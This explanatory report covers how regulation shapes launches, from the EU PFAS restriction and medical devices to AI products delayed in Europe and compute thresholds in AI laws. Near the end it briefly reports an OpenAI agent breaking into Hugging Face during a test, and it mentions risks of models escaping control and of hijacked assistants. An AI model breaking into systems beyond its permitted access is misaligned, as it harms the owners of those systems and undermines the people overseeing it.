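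Critics call the proposed EU restriction on PFAS either too broad or too lenient. The risk committee acknowledges limited evidence that fluoropolymers, the solid plastics in non-stick pans and industrial seals, are toxic or accumulate in living things, though making and discarding them releases other PFAS. A ban that treats them like PFOA could impose large costs for a smaller gain in safety. Environmental groups want few exemptions with strict time limits, according to EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026). Under the draft opinion, most exemptions would last 13.5 years, according to National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026). Swissinfo's *Bruselas celebra dictamen que pide restricción general de PFAS, con exenciones específicas* cites a study for the European Commission that put the cost of inaction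 on PFAS at about €440 billion by 2050.

The Commission must now draft the restriction, and member states will vote on it. Law firms disagree about the timing. White & Case's *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026) expects adoption in 2027, while the National Law Review article expects publication in 2029 or 2030. Until then, companies have a strong reason to argue that their use should be exempt, and those that don't expect an exemption have a reason to look for materials outside the class.

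Dosunmu and colleagues suggest a narrower remedy. They would require fuller safety data for any substance that replaces a restricted one, whatever its tonnage, including early screening for persistence and for harm to reproduction and development. This would close the gap in the 40-tonne example without banning a safer relative along with the harmful ones. It would also raise the cost of launching a small-volume substitute, including a safer one, unless regulators paired it with an incentive such as the faster review that some safer pesticides receive. The tests would have to cover more than the original chemical's known hazard, or they would miss effects like the PPARγ activity of the BPA alternatives.

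## Launching first where approval is fastest

A company that needs approval for a product in several countries can start selling it unchanged wherever approval comes soonest, as Johnson & Johnson did with its Cypher stent. Chemical companies, by contrast, usually respond to a restriction by changing the substance.

### How a company picks the order

A company with enough money and staff can apply everywhere at once and start selling in each country as soon as the regulator there approves. A small company often has to take one market at a time, so the order matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device would earn $2 million a month in Europe and $6 million a month in the United States, and that American approval takes 36 months. A company that starts with Europe earns $72 million there while it waits for American approval. A company that starts with the United States earns $6 million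 a month there while it waits for European approval. The table shows what each order earns before the device is on sale in both markets.

| European approval time | Europe first | United States first |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | $72 million | $54 million |
| 12 months | $72 million | $72 million |
| 18 months | $72 million | $108 million |

Launching in Europe first can be the better choice even though its market is only a third the size of America's, as long as European approval is fast enough. If European approval slows from 9 months to 18, launching in America first becomes better, even if American rules don't change.

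The evidence a regulator requires also affects where a company launches first, because the company pays for trials before it earns anything. Early sales in Europe can help pay for an American trial and show the company how surgeons use the device and what goes wrong. Where approval isn't the obstacle, commercial priorities decide the order of launches. One approval can cover the whole EU, but drug companies have still tended to stagger their launches from country to country, as *The EU Health Technology Assessment Regulation Halo Effect* notes.

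### Why Europe came first

Until 2021, a company could sell a high-risk device throughout the EU once a notified body, a private organisation that certifies products, accepted that it was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also wanted proof of effectiveness, usually from a large randomised trial. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that European bodies approved between 2005 and 2010. Of the 206 also approved in the United States, 63 percent were approved in Europe first. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives Europe's median head start as one month for devices that took the 510(k) route in the United States and 36.3 months for those that needed a new premarket approval.

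*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) examines what Europeans gained and lost from this arrangement, using monthly sales of heart stents at 416 European and 372 American hospitals from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average, and American doctors among 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier, and 81 percent of the stents sold in Europe never reached the United States. But Europeans had less evidence about the stents they used. Among stents with published trials, the median one entering the American market had been through trials with 1,313 patients, compared with 280 for the median one entering Europe.

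The economists then looked at whether doctors learned anything useful from the extra testing. Some stents already on sale in Europe were going through American trials, and others were not. European doctors were about equally unsure of both groups at first. As the trials went on, their use of the stents being tested rose and became steadier, while their use of the others did neither. Doctors seem to have learned from the trials and hardly at all from using the stents, probably because nobody systematically recorded which patients did well with which stent. An early launch therefore produced little public knowledge about a stent, though manufacturers may have learned more privately.

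### Testing against delay

Grennan and Town modeled how much testing would have been best. In their model, each extra month of trials makes doctors surer of a stent's quality but delays the stent and costs its maker $1.6 million, a figure from Makower and colleagues' industry survey. Total benefits to patients and companies were highest when trials ran 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. That would have raised them by about 4 to 6 percent, depending on how many companies would have given up instead of paying for the trials. The American delay, 10 months for all stents and 17 for the newer drug-coated ones, was statistically hard to distinguish from the best policy.

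Europe was partly relying on American trials. In the model, European benefits would have fallen by 6.4 percent if the United States had dropped its extra requirements. Once the economists counted what Europeans learned from those trials, the gain from stricter European rules shrank to between 1 and 3 percent. If new stents had varied half as much in quality, almost no extra testing would have been worthwhile, so the estimate can't be carried over to other devices. The study compares two levels of evidence about effectiveness and doesn't estimate the value of basic safety checks, which both regions required.

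Hwang and colleagues found that by early 2016, regulators or companies had issued safety alerts or recalls for 27 percent of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, compared with 14 percent of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjusting for device type, company size and other differences, they found that the rate was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 6.2).

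Part of the raw gap arises because all 77 American-first devices had passed both reviews, while 103 of the European-first devices had passed only the European one. The adjusted figure accounts for this, but it can't fully account for companies taking their riskier designs to Europe because the review there was lighter. If they did, the gap would partly reflect which devices went to Europe first. Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls, but it compared only devices sold in both regions, leaving out those that never reached the United States. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* notes that AdvaMed, the American device makers' trade association, paid for a consulting firm's comparison of this kind.

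### The move to the United States

After scandals over breast implants and metal-on-metal hips, the EU replaced its old rules with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021 and requires more clinical evidence. Companies soon changed their launch plans. In MedTech Europe's *Survey Report analysing the availability of Medical Devices in 2022* (2022), about half of the manufacturers said they were making the EU a lower priority for first approval, or would do so. Medical Design Sourcing's *Has the CE mark lost its appeal for novel medical device developers?* reports a similar result from a Boston Consulting Group and UCLA Biodesign centre survey of 102 companies. In *The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation*, about 42 percent of high-risk device makers planned to launch first in the United States or another market.

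Two years later, 138 device makers answered the survey reported in MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024). Large companies chose the EU for a first launch 33 percent less often than before the regulation took effect, and small companies 19 percent less often. Certifying a device's technical documents took an average of 21.8 months, and steps before or after the review took up more than half of the total certification time.

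MedTech Europe is a trade association that wants lighter rules, and its members had reason to stress how many launches Europe was losing. Launch plans also don't show where companies actually launched. *Recent regulatory developments in EU Medical Device Regulation* cites better evidence, a UCLA Biodesign analysis of approvals from 2010 to 2022 that found a shift toward the United States, though it may overlap with the centre's survey. Some of the shift probably comes from improvements at the FDA. MedTech Dive reports that two thirds of companies in a Boston Consulting Group survey thought the FDA had adapted well to digital technology, compared with 34 percent for the EU.

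The EU has already given companies more time to move older devices to the new rules. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader revision that would end the automatic five-year expiry of certificates and speed up reviews of breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions. The Commission's aims include competitiveness as well as patient safety, according to BVMed (2025), a German trade association that surveyed manufacturers to support the revision. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the revision before it can take effect.

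### AI products that reached the EU late

Most AI software needs no premarket approval in the EU, so a company that releases an assistant there months later than elsewhere is usually avoiding a legal risk or finishing the product. The table lists some prominent cases and the reasons the companies gave.

| Product | Release elsewhere | Law the company blamed | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
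| Meta AI, an assistant | From September 2023 | Data protection | March 2025, as text chat only, nine months after Meta paused the launch |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | September 2024 | No single law | Licence excluded EU companies and residents, and did so again for Llama 4 in April 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | October 2024 | Digital Markets Act | End of March 2025, five months late |
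| OpenAI's Sora, a video generator | December 2024 | None | End of February 2025, under three months late |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | Digital Markets Act | December 2025, three months late |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Autumn 2026 | Digital Markets Act | Still unavailable in early November 2026 |

None of these companies named the AI Act, though Meta's complaint about unpredictable European regulation could include it. Meta stopped its assistant's launch in June 2024 after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. OpenAI also held Sora back in Britain, where EU law doesn't apply. These well-known delays aren't a representative sample, and nobody seems to have counted how many AI products reached the EU on time.

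The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers to give rivals access comparable to what they give their own services. Siri AI can read a user's messages and act inside other apps, so Apple would have to let competing assistants do something similar. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that this would expose private data to assistants that attackers could hijack. Apple says the Commission rejected all of its proposals, including a plan to open access gradually over 18 months. According to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met European privacy and security standards.

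Siri AI has worked on Macs in the EU since September 2026. 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won’t be available on iPhones in the EU* explains that the gatekeeper requirements for iPhones don't cover Macs. Data protection law and the AI Act apply to both devices, so the DMA is the most likely legal reason for the difference.

Counting the months a feature arrived late in Europe overstates the delay the DMA caused. Heute's *Apple-KI* notes that Siri AI worked without restrictions only in American English, and German was still missing in November, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. In South Korea, which has no DMA, Apple promised a more personal Siri in Korean for April 2025 and delivered it in October 2026, according to Lautier's *Siri sur iPhone 16*. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added support for several European languages.

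### Whether the order changes what companies build

A company can change its launch order without changing the product. Apple, for example, sells the same Siri AI on European Macs as elsewhere. But a company that expects to sell in a strict market may leave out whatever makes approval hard. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Early Feasibility Studies for Digital Health Technologies*, interviewees described companies that delayed some innovative features in their EU products or dropped them. Meta AI arrived in Europe without the image tools that Americans already had. European regulation led Apple to hold something back too, but also to design an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants would reach a user's data in Europe.

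The effect on earlier research is harder to see. Grennan and Town take the supply of new stents as given, so their study can't show which stents were never developed. It does show that patients gained from a wider variety of stents, while average quality stayed flat. A stent for an unusual kind of blockage has a small market, so its sales are the least likely to cover the cost of a long trial. If Europe's lighter rules kept such stents on the market, stricter rules would probably reduce variety first, though nobody appears to have tested this.

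*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 model in which a long approval uses up a device's patent life, as long cancer trials do for drugs. Unlike drugs, devices get no extra protection in the EU to make up for the lost time. The model estimates that three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13 percent. The stated margin of error is under one percentage point either way, but it doesn't cover possible errors in the model itself. In the 2024 MedTech Europe survey, more companies reported a decline in new-device development than an increase, which is consistent with the model. Companies also reported spending more on research, though some of that may have gone toward evidence for existing devices.

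### Delay as a bargaining tool

Apple could also be holding Siri AI back to put pressure on the Commission. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman suspects that Apple may be counting on frustrated users to apply that pressure, according to appgefahren's *Siri AI lässt Europa weiter warten*. Apple put the DMA in the headline of its announcement, and in September 2025 it had urged the EU to repeal the law. Fakti.bg's *Apple vs. EU* reports that officials in Brussels also regard the delay as a unilateral decision meant to build public pressure.

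Delay is also a tactic that costs Apple little. A device maker that stays out of Europe earns nothing there, while Apple goes on selling iPhones without the new assistant. But this weakens the case that the delay is a tactic, because a company that loses little by waiting has less reason to hurry through a difficult redesign, even if it isn't trying to influence anyone. Apple's security concerns are also real, since an attacker who took over an assistant that can read messages and make purchases could do a lot of damage.

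mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* reports that by early November Apple was calling its talks with the EU "constructive", and predicts a European launch in spring 2027. The terms of that launch will provide some evidence about Apple's motive for the delay. If the Commission accepts the gradual opening that Apple says the Commission rejected before June, Apple will have gained from waiting, whether or not it delayed Siri AI for that purpose.

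## Where AI laws draw their lines

Apple blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, for keeping Siri AI off European iPhones. Laws written specifically for AI classify models and developers by training compute, revenue or type of model. A developer that meets a law's criteria usually has to test, document or report something. As of December 2026, no such law in the European Union or the United States requires developers of general-purpose models to get a regulator's approval before release.

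| Where | The line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content |
| EU | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Also evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| EU | Further training that uses more than a third of the original model's compute | The company that modified the model takes on a provider's duties |
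| California, since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | A basic transparency report for each new model, incident reports |
| California | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same combination | Similar duties |
| Illinois | Much the same combination | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

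Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typical of training. If it runs at a third of that speed in practice and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^23 operations costs roughly $170,000, one of 10^25 about $17 million and one of 10^26 about $170 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. The European and Californian totals both include the developer's own post-training.

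### The European Union

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it gives no number. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 supplied the figure of 10^23 FLOP of training compute, ten times the one in its April draft. The figure is only an indication, since a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training used. Providers of general-purpose models must document them. They must also adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content, as 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* notes.

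The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, the provider must meet the heavier duties listed in The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

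The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, based on criteria such as performance and number of users (EY, 2025). The Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A developer that trains a very capable model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has no guarantee of staying in the lighter category. This weakens the incentive to stop just below the threshold, but also makes it harder for developers to plan.

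Many companies start with another company's model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if its training uses more than a third of the original's compute. If it can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a second company could add 1.9 × 10^25, nearly twice the systemic-risk threshold for a new model, without taking on a provider's duties. The original provider remains responsible for the original model.

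Open-source models get a partial exemption. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and usage information under a free licence needn't prepare the technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, and it loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk. The guidelines also deny the exemption to providers that charge for the model or restrict who may use it. Meta's Llama models probably wouldn't qualify, because their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

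Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Thresholds have less effect if nobody checks who has crossed them, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that judged the planned staff and budget inadequate for the work.

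### California, New York and Illinois

All three states define a frontier model and a large frontier developer in much the same way, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's SB 53, the first of the three laws, covers foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised biology model can therefore fall outside the law even if training it took more than 10^26 operations. The law has no exemption for open-weight models.

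In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million a year to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups. To reduce opposition, legislators later raised it to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). The threshold counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the law by training its models in a small subsidiary.

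A developer above both lines must publish a safety framework and update it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists what the framework must describe, including internal governance, protection for unreleased weights and plans for responding to incidents. The framework addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer above the compute line alone has only the basic reporting duties, and the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation don't apply to it.

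Tam's law-firm overview, *United States*, also describes a narrower Connecticut law that covers whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks.

### Disclosure duties and their cost

The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Unlike premarket approval, transparency duties need not cost a developer months of sales, because it can release a model on the day it publishes its transparency report.

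Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the duties in the table cost. The nearest figure covers a different part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

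Without an estimate, the size of the notch at each line is uncertain, but it probably matters more at the European one. Suppose, for illustration, that the heavier duties cost $10 million a year. That is at most 2 percent of revenue for a company above California's revenue line, and about 6 percent of the cost of renting compute for a training run of 10^26 operations. At 10^25 operations, it is about 60 percent of the rental cost, and the EU has no revenue test to exempt small providers. The figure leaves out less direct costs. For example, California can fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little.

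### Voluntary review and pending federal bills

Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The White House has instead set up a voluntary pre-release review. In July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model and whether the review was truly voluntary.

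A second voluntary arrangement, the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, has no threshold and covers only its signatories. They agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Congress has several proposals for binding rules:

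| Proposal | Coverage | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Government testing and safety standards |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers, defined by compute, revenue and spending | Safety frameworks and independent verification |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million in revenue | A working means of shutdown, incident reports |
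| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large training runs, and either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Testing, safety plans and outside evaluators |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10^25 operations | A pause until a new department has written safety rules |

The first three bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Only MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, requires approval before every covered release. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary review is less optional than its name implies.

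Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of this would begin after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost at once. Neither the newsletter's comparison nor the sponsors' release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) gives a compute or revenue threshold for which developers the draft covers.

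FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23 as the frontier-oversight core of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan, a Democrat, has since been rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

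The AI Kill Switch Act has the narrowest coverage of the proposals with figures in the table. It applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Read literally, this would exempt any new system at launch, however capable. The bill also excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others and incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it began inside a test and used an unreleased model.

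Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would fall under its own draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The coverage test in the table comes from the framework Anthropic published in June. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter legislation on November 30. It would include risk assessments before training and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

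Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will have difficulty regulating AI, partly because President Trump resists anything that could hold back the industry.

### Tests joined by "and" or "or"

California's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer that stays under either one avoids them. Either high compute or designation is enough to trigger the EU's systemic-risk duties, so a developer has to avoid both. Anthropic's draft combines the two forms. The table below shows the difference using invented companies. Its last column assumes that a "very large" run means more than 10^26 operations.

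| Company | Compute of its largest model | AI revenue | AI research spending | EU systemic-risk duties | California's heavier duties | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 3 × 10^26 | $5 billion | $4 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | 3 × 10^26 | $50 million | $2 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large software company | 5 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $2 billion | Yes | No | No |
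| Maker of a small but very capable model | 8 × 10^24 | $1 billion | $500 million | Only if designated | No | No |

California's revenue test can miss a start-up that spends billions of investors' money on a dangerous model before it sells anything, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover that start-up. Neither test covers a company that builds a strong model cheaply.

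To spare small companies, legislators usually add a second condition that a company must meet before a law covers it, but this also gives large companies another way to avoid the law. Staying under a revenue threshold is probably not much use to them. French firms did stop growing at 49 employees, but few AI companies would give up sales beyond $500 million to avoid publishing a safety framework. A company that wants to avoid the heavier American duties is more likely to change how it trains its models.

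### Who can move a line

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below it. Chips also get cheaper, so a growing number of ordinary companies cross it. A threshold set in dollars allows more compute as chips get cheaper. On the earlier assumptions, the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, and it would buy twice as many if rental prices halved.

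The Commission can change the EU's 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, but there was no sign by early December 2026 that it had. California's legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the state's definitions. A state department will recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. A 2025 Senate bill would let the energy secretary propose a new compute threshold, subject to Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the superintelligence ban, a new department would adjust the figure every year.

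The July version of FRONTIER would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would help if cheaper chips brought too many ordinary companies under the rules, but not if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

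## Whether compute thresholds shift AI research toward efficiency, distillation and post-training

A developer that wants to avoid the duties above a compute threshold can train a smaller model than it had planned and accept a weaker result, or it can look for methods that get the same abilities from less computation. A shift to smaller models should be visible in the sizes of the models that developers release, but efficiency research is much harder to attribute to a rule, because every developer wants cheaper training anyway.

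### Models around the two lines

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, keeps a public list of very large models. In mid-2025 it listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the European line for systemic risk. It thought another 22 were probably below the line but couldn't rule them out. Sorting the 25 models that have a numerical estimate gives:

| Estimated training compute | Models | Examples |
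|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 | Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4.5 |
| 8 to 16 × 10^25 | 1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| 16 to 32 × 10^25 | 0 | |
| 32 to 64 × 10^25 | 1 | Grok-3 |

Six of the nine models in the top row are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a slightly smaller run would have put them below the line. If many developers were stopping at 10^25, there should be unusually few models in that range. This is weak evidence against avoidance, because the whole list predates August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and GPT-4 and Inflection-2 came out before negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The list is more useful as a record of the sizes developers chose before those duties applied.

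The list also leaves out models below the threshold, so it can't show whether models cluster just under it. Some well-known models do fall just below, including Meta's Llama 3 70B and its video generator Movie Gen. Too few models were above the American threshold of 10^26 to form any pattern. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number at two in April 2025.

A developer could settle the question by saying that it deliberately kept a model's training compute below a threshold, but none seems to have said so publicly. Companies have little reason to admit this, because the European Commission can designate a capable model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, and an admission might prompt it to do so.

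### Why a cluster would be hard to detect

Ito and Sallee's study of Japanese cars used exact weights for more than a thousand versions a year, whereas AI researchers have a few dozen models and often only rough estimates of their compute. Epoch AI considers its "Confident" compute figures accurate within a factor of 3, its "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30.

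When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and two wrongly exceeded the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. A model in the Llama 3 family took 6.3 × 10^24, but the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25.

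If ten developers each stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, errors of a factor of 2.2 would spread estimates of their compute from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, and several would appear to have crossed the 10^25 threshold. One assumption raised Epoch's estimate for Inflection-2.5 to that threshold. Its developer reported using 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch assumed that the model had used at least as much compute as its predecessor, and listed it at 1.0 × 10^25.

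Rapid growth in training compute also makes a bunching study harder. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. The smooth curve that the study needs therefore shifts a long way every year. Pooling several years mixes different curves, but using a single year leaves almost no data.

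A cluster of models near a compute threshold could also have causes other than the rule that set it. Developers may stop near 10^25 operations because it is a round number or because their chips can't manage more. A cluster below 10^26 would be hard to trace to one rule, because an American executive order, since revoked, used that figure for its reporting duty before California and New York adopted it.

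A forecast could serve as the counterfactual instead. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicted 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It notes that rules may make releases above a compute threshold less attractive, in which case its counts would be too high. But the ranges are so wide that a large effect could go undetected. If developers would have released 200 models above 10^25 FLOP and the rules deterred a third of them, about 133 would remain, which is still within the forecast range.

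### What a lab gives up by stopping

A calculation is more useful here than the data. Suppose a lab's best plan is a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but it stops at 10^25 to avoid the systemic-risk duties. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. The lab therefore ends up with a model of the size it would have built about five months earlier.

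| Planned run | Setback from stopping at 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.4 months |
| 2 × 10^25 | 5 months |
| 5 × 10^25 | 12 months |
| 10^26 | 17 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 29 months |

The last row is about the size of Grok 4, the largest known training run according to Epoch AI. The table somewhat overstates the loss of ability because training methods also improve. If those improvements triple what a lab gets from each operation every year, the two trends together amount to fifteenfold annual growth, and halving a run sets a lab back about three months instead of five.

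Staying at the threshold also puts a growing lab further behind each year. A lab that wanted 2 × 10^25 this year will want 10^26 next year, and by then stopping at 10^25 would set it back 17 months. Compliance costs probably change much less from year to year. So although French firms can stay at 49 employees for years, a lab that keeps pace with the frontier would have reason to cross the threshold quite soon.

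The earlier illustrative compliance cost of $10 million a year is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in yearly revenue. Complying is cheaper for that company if a five-month setback would cost it more than 1 percent of its sales. For a lab with $20 million in revenue, the same duties would take half, and the lab might well stop below the threshold. Stopping would also save about $17 million in computing, but the lab had planned to spend that money because it expected the larger model to be worth more.

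Any bunching should therefore come from small developers whose planned training compute was only slightly above the threshold. Outsiders also know the least about these developers. Epoch reviewed the recent releases of seven large companies exhaustively and those of other organisations only briefly.

### More ability from each counted operation

Even if no lab limits its training compute to stay under a threshold, research could still be moving toward methods that improve a model while adding little to the compute that is counted. The best-documented case is reinforcement learning after pre-training, the first large training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training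 effectively, which produced the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Epoch estimates that the new techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly ten. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Similarly, a model that took 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP to train would need only 1.1 × 10^25, which would move it from just above California's threshold to just above the EU's. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

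The saving may not last, because post-training counts toward the totals too. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from the cheaper model, that would give:

| Months later | Pre-training (FLOP) | Post-training (FLOP) | Counted total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
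| 8 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

Total compute would return to its original level within eight months, though the model would be much better. Epoch wrote in September 2025 that this growth in post-training compute probably couldn't continue for much more than a year, because post-training would soon use most of the compute budget. Post-training therefore gives a developer more capability per counted operation, but a developer that keeps expanding it will still cross the threshold.

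Counts of large models can't show whether developers made this shift. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a base model and everything post-trained from it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, count once.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to computation during use. A reasoning model can often do better on a hard question if it writes more intermediate steps, or answers several times and picks the best attempt. As an illustration, not a measurement, the paper suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly may take only 10^24 in one that compensates with more computation during use. Legal scholars and AI researchers have identified several similar gaps.

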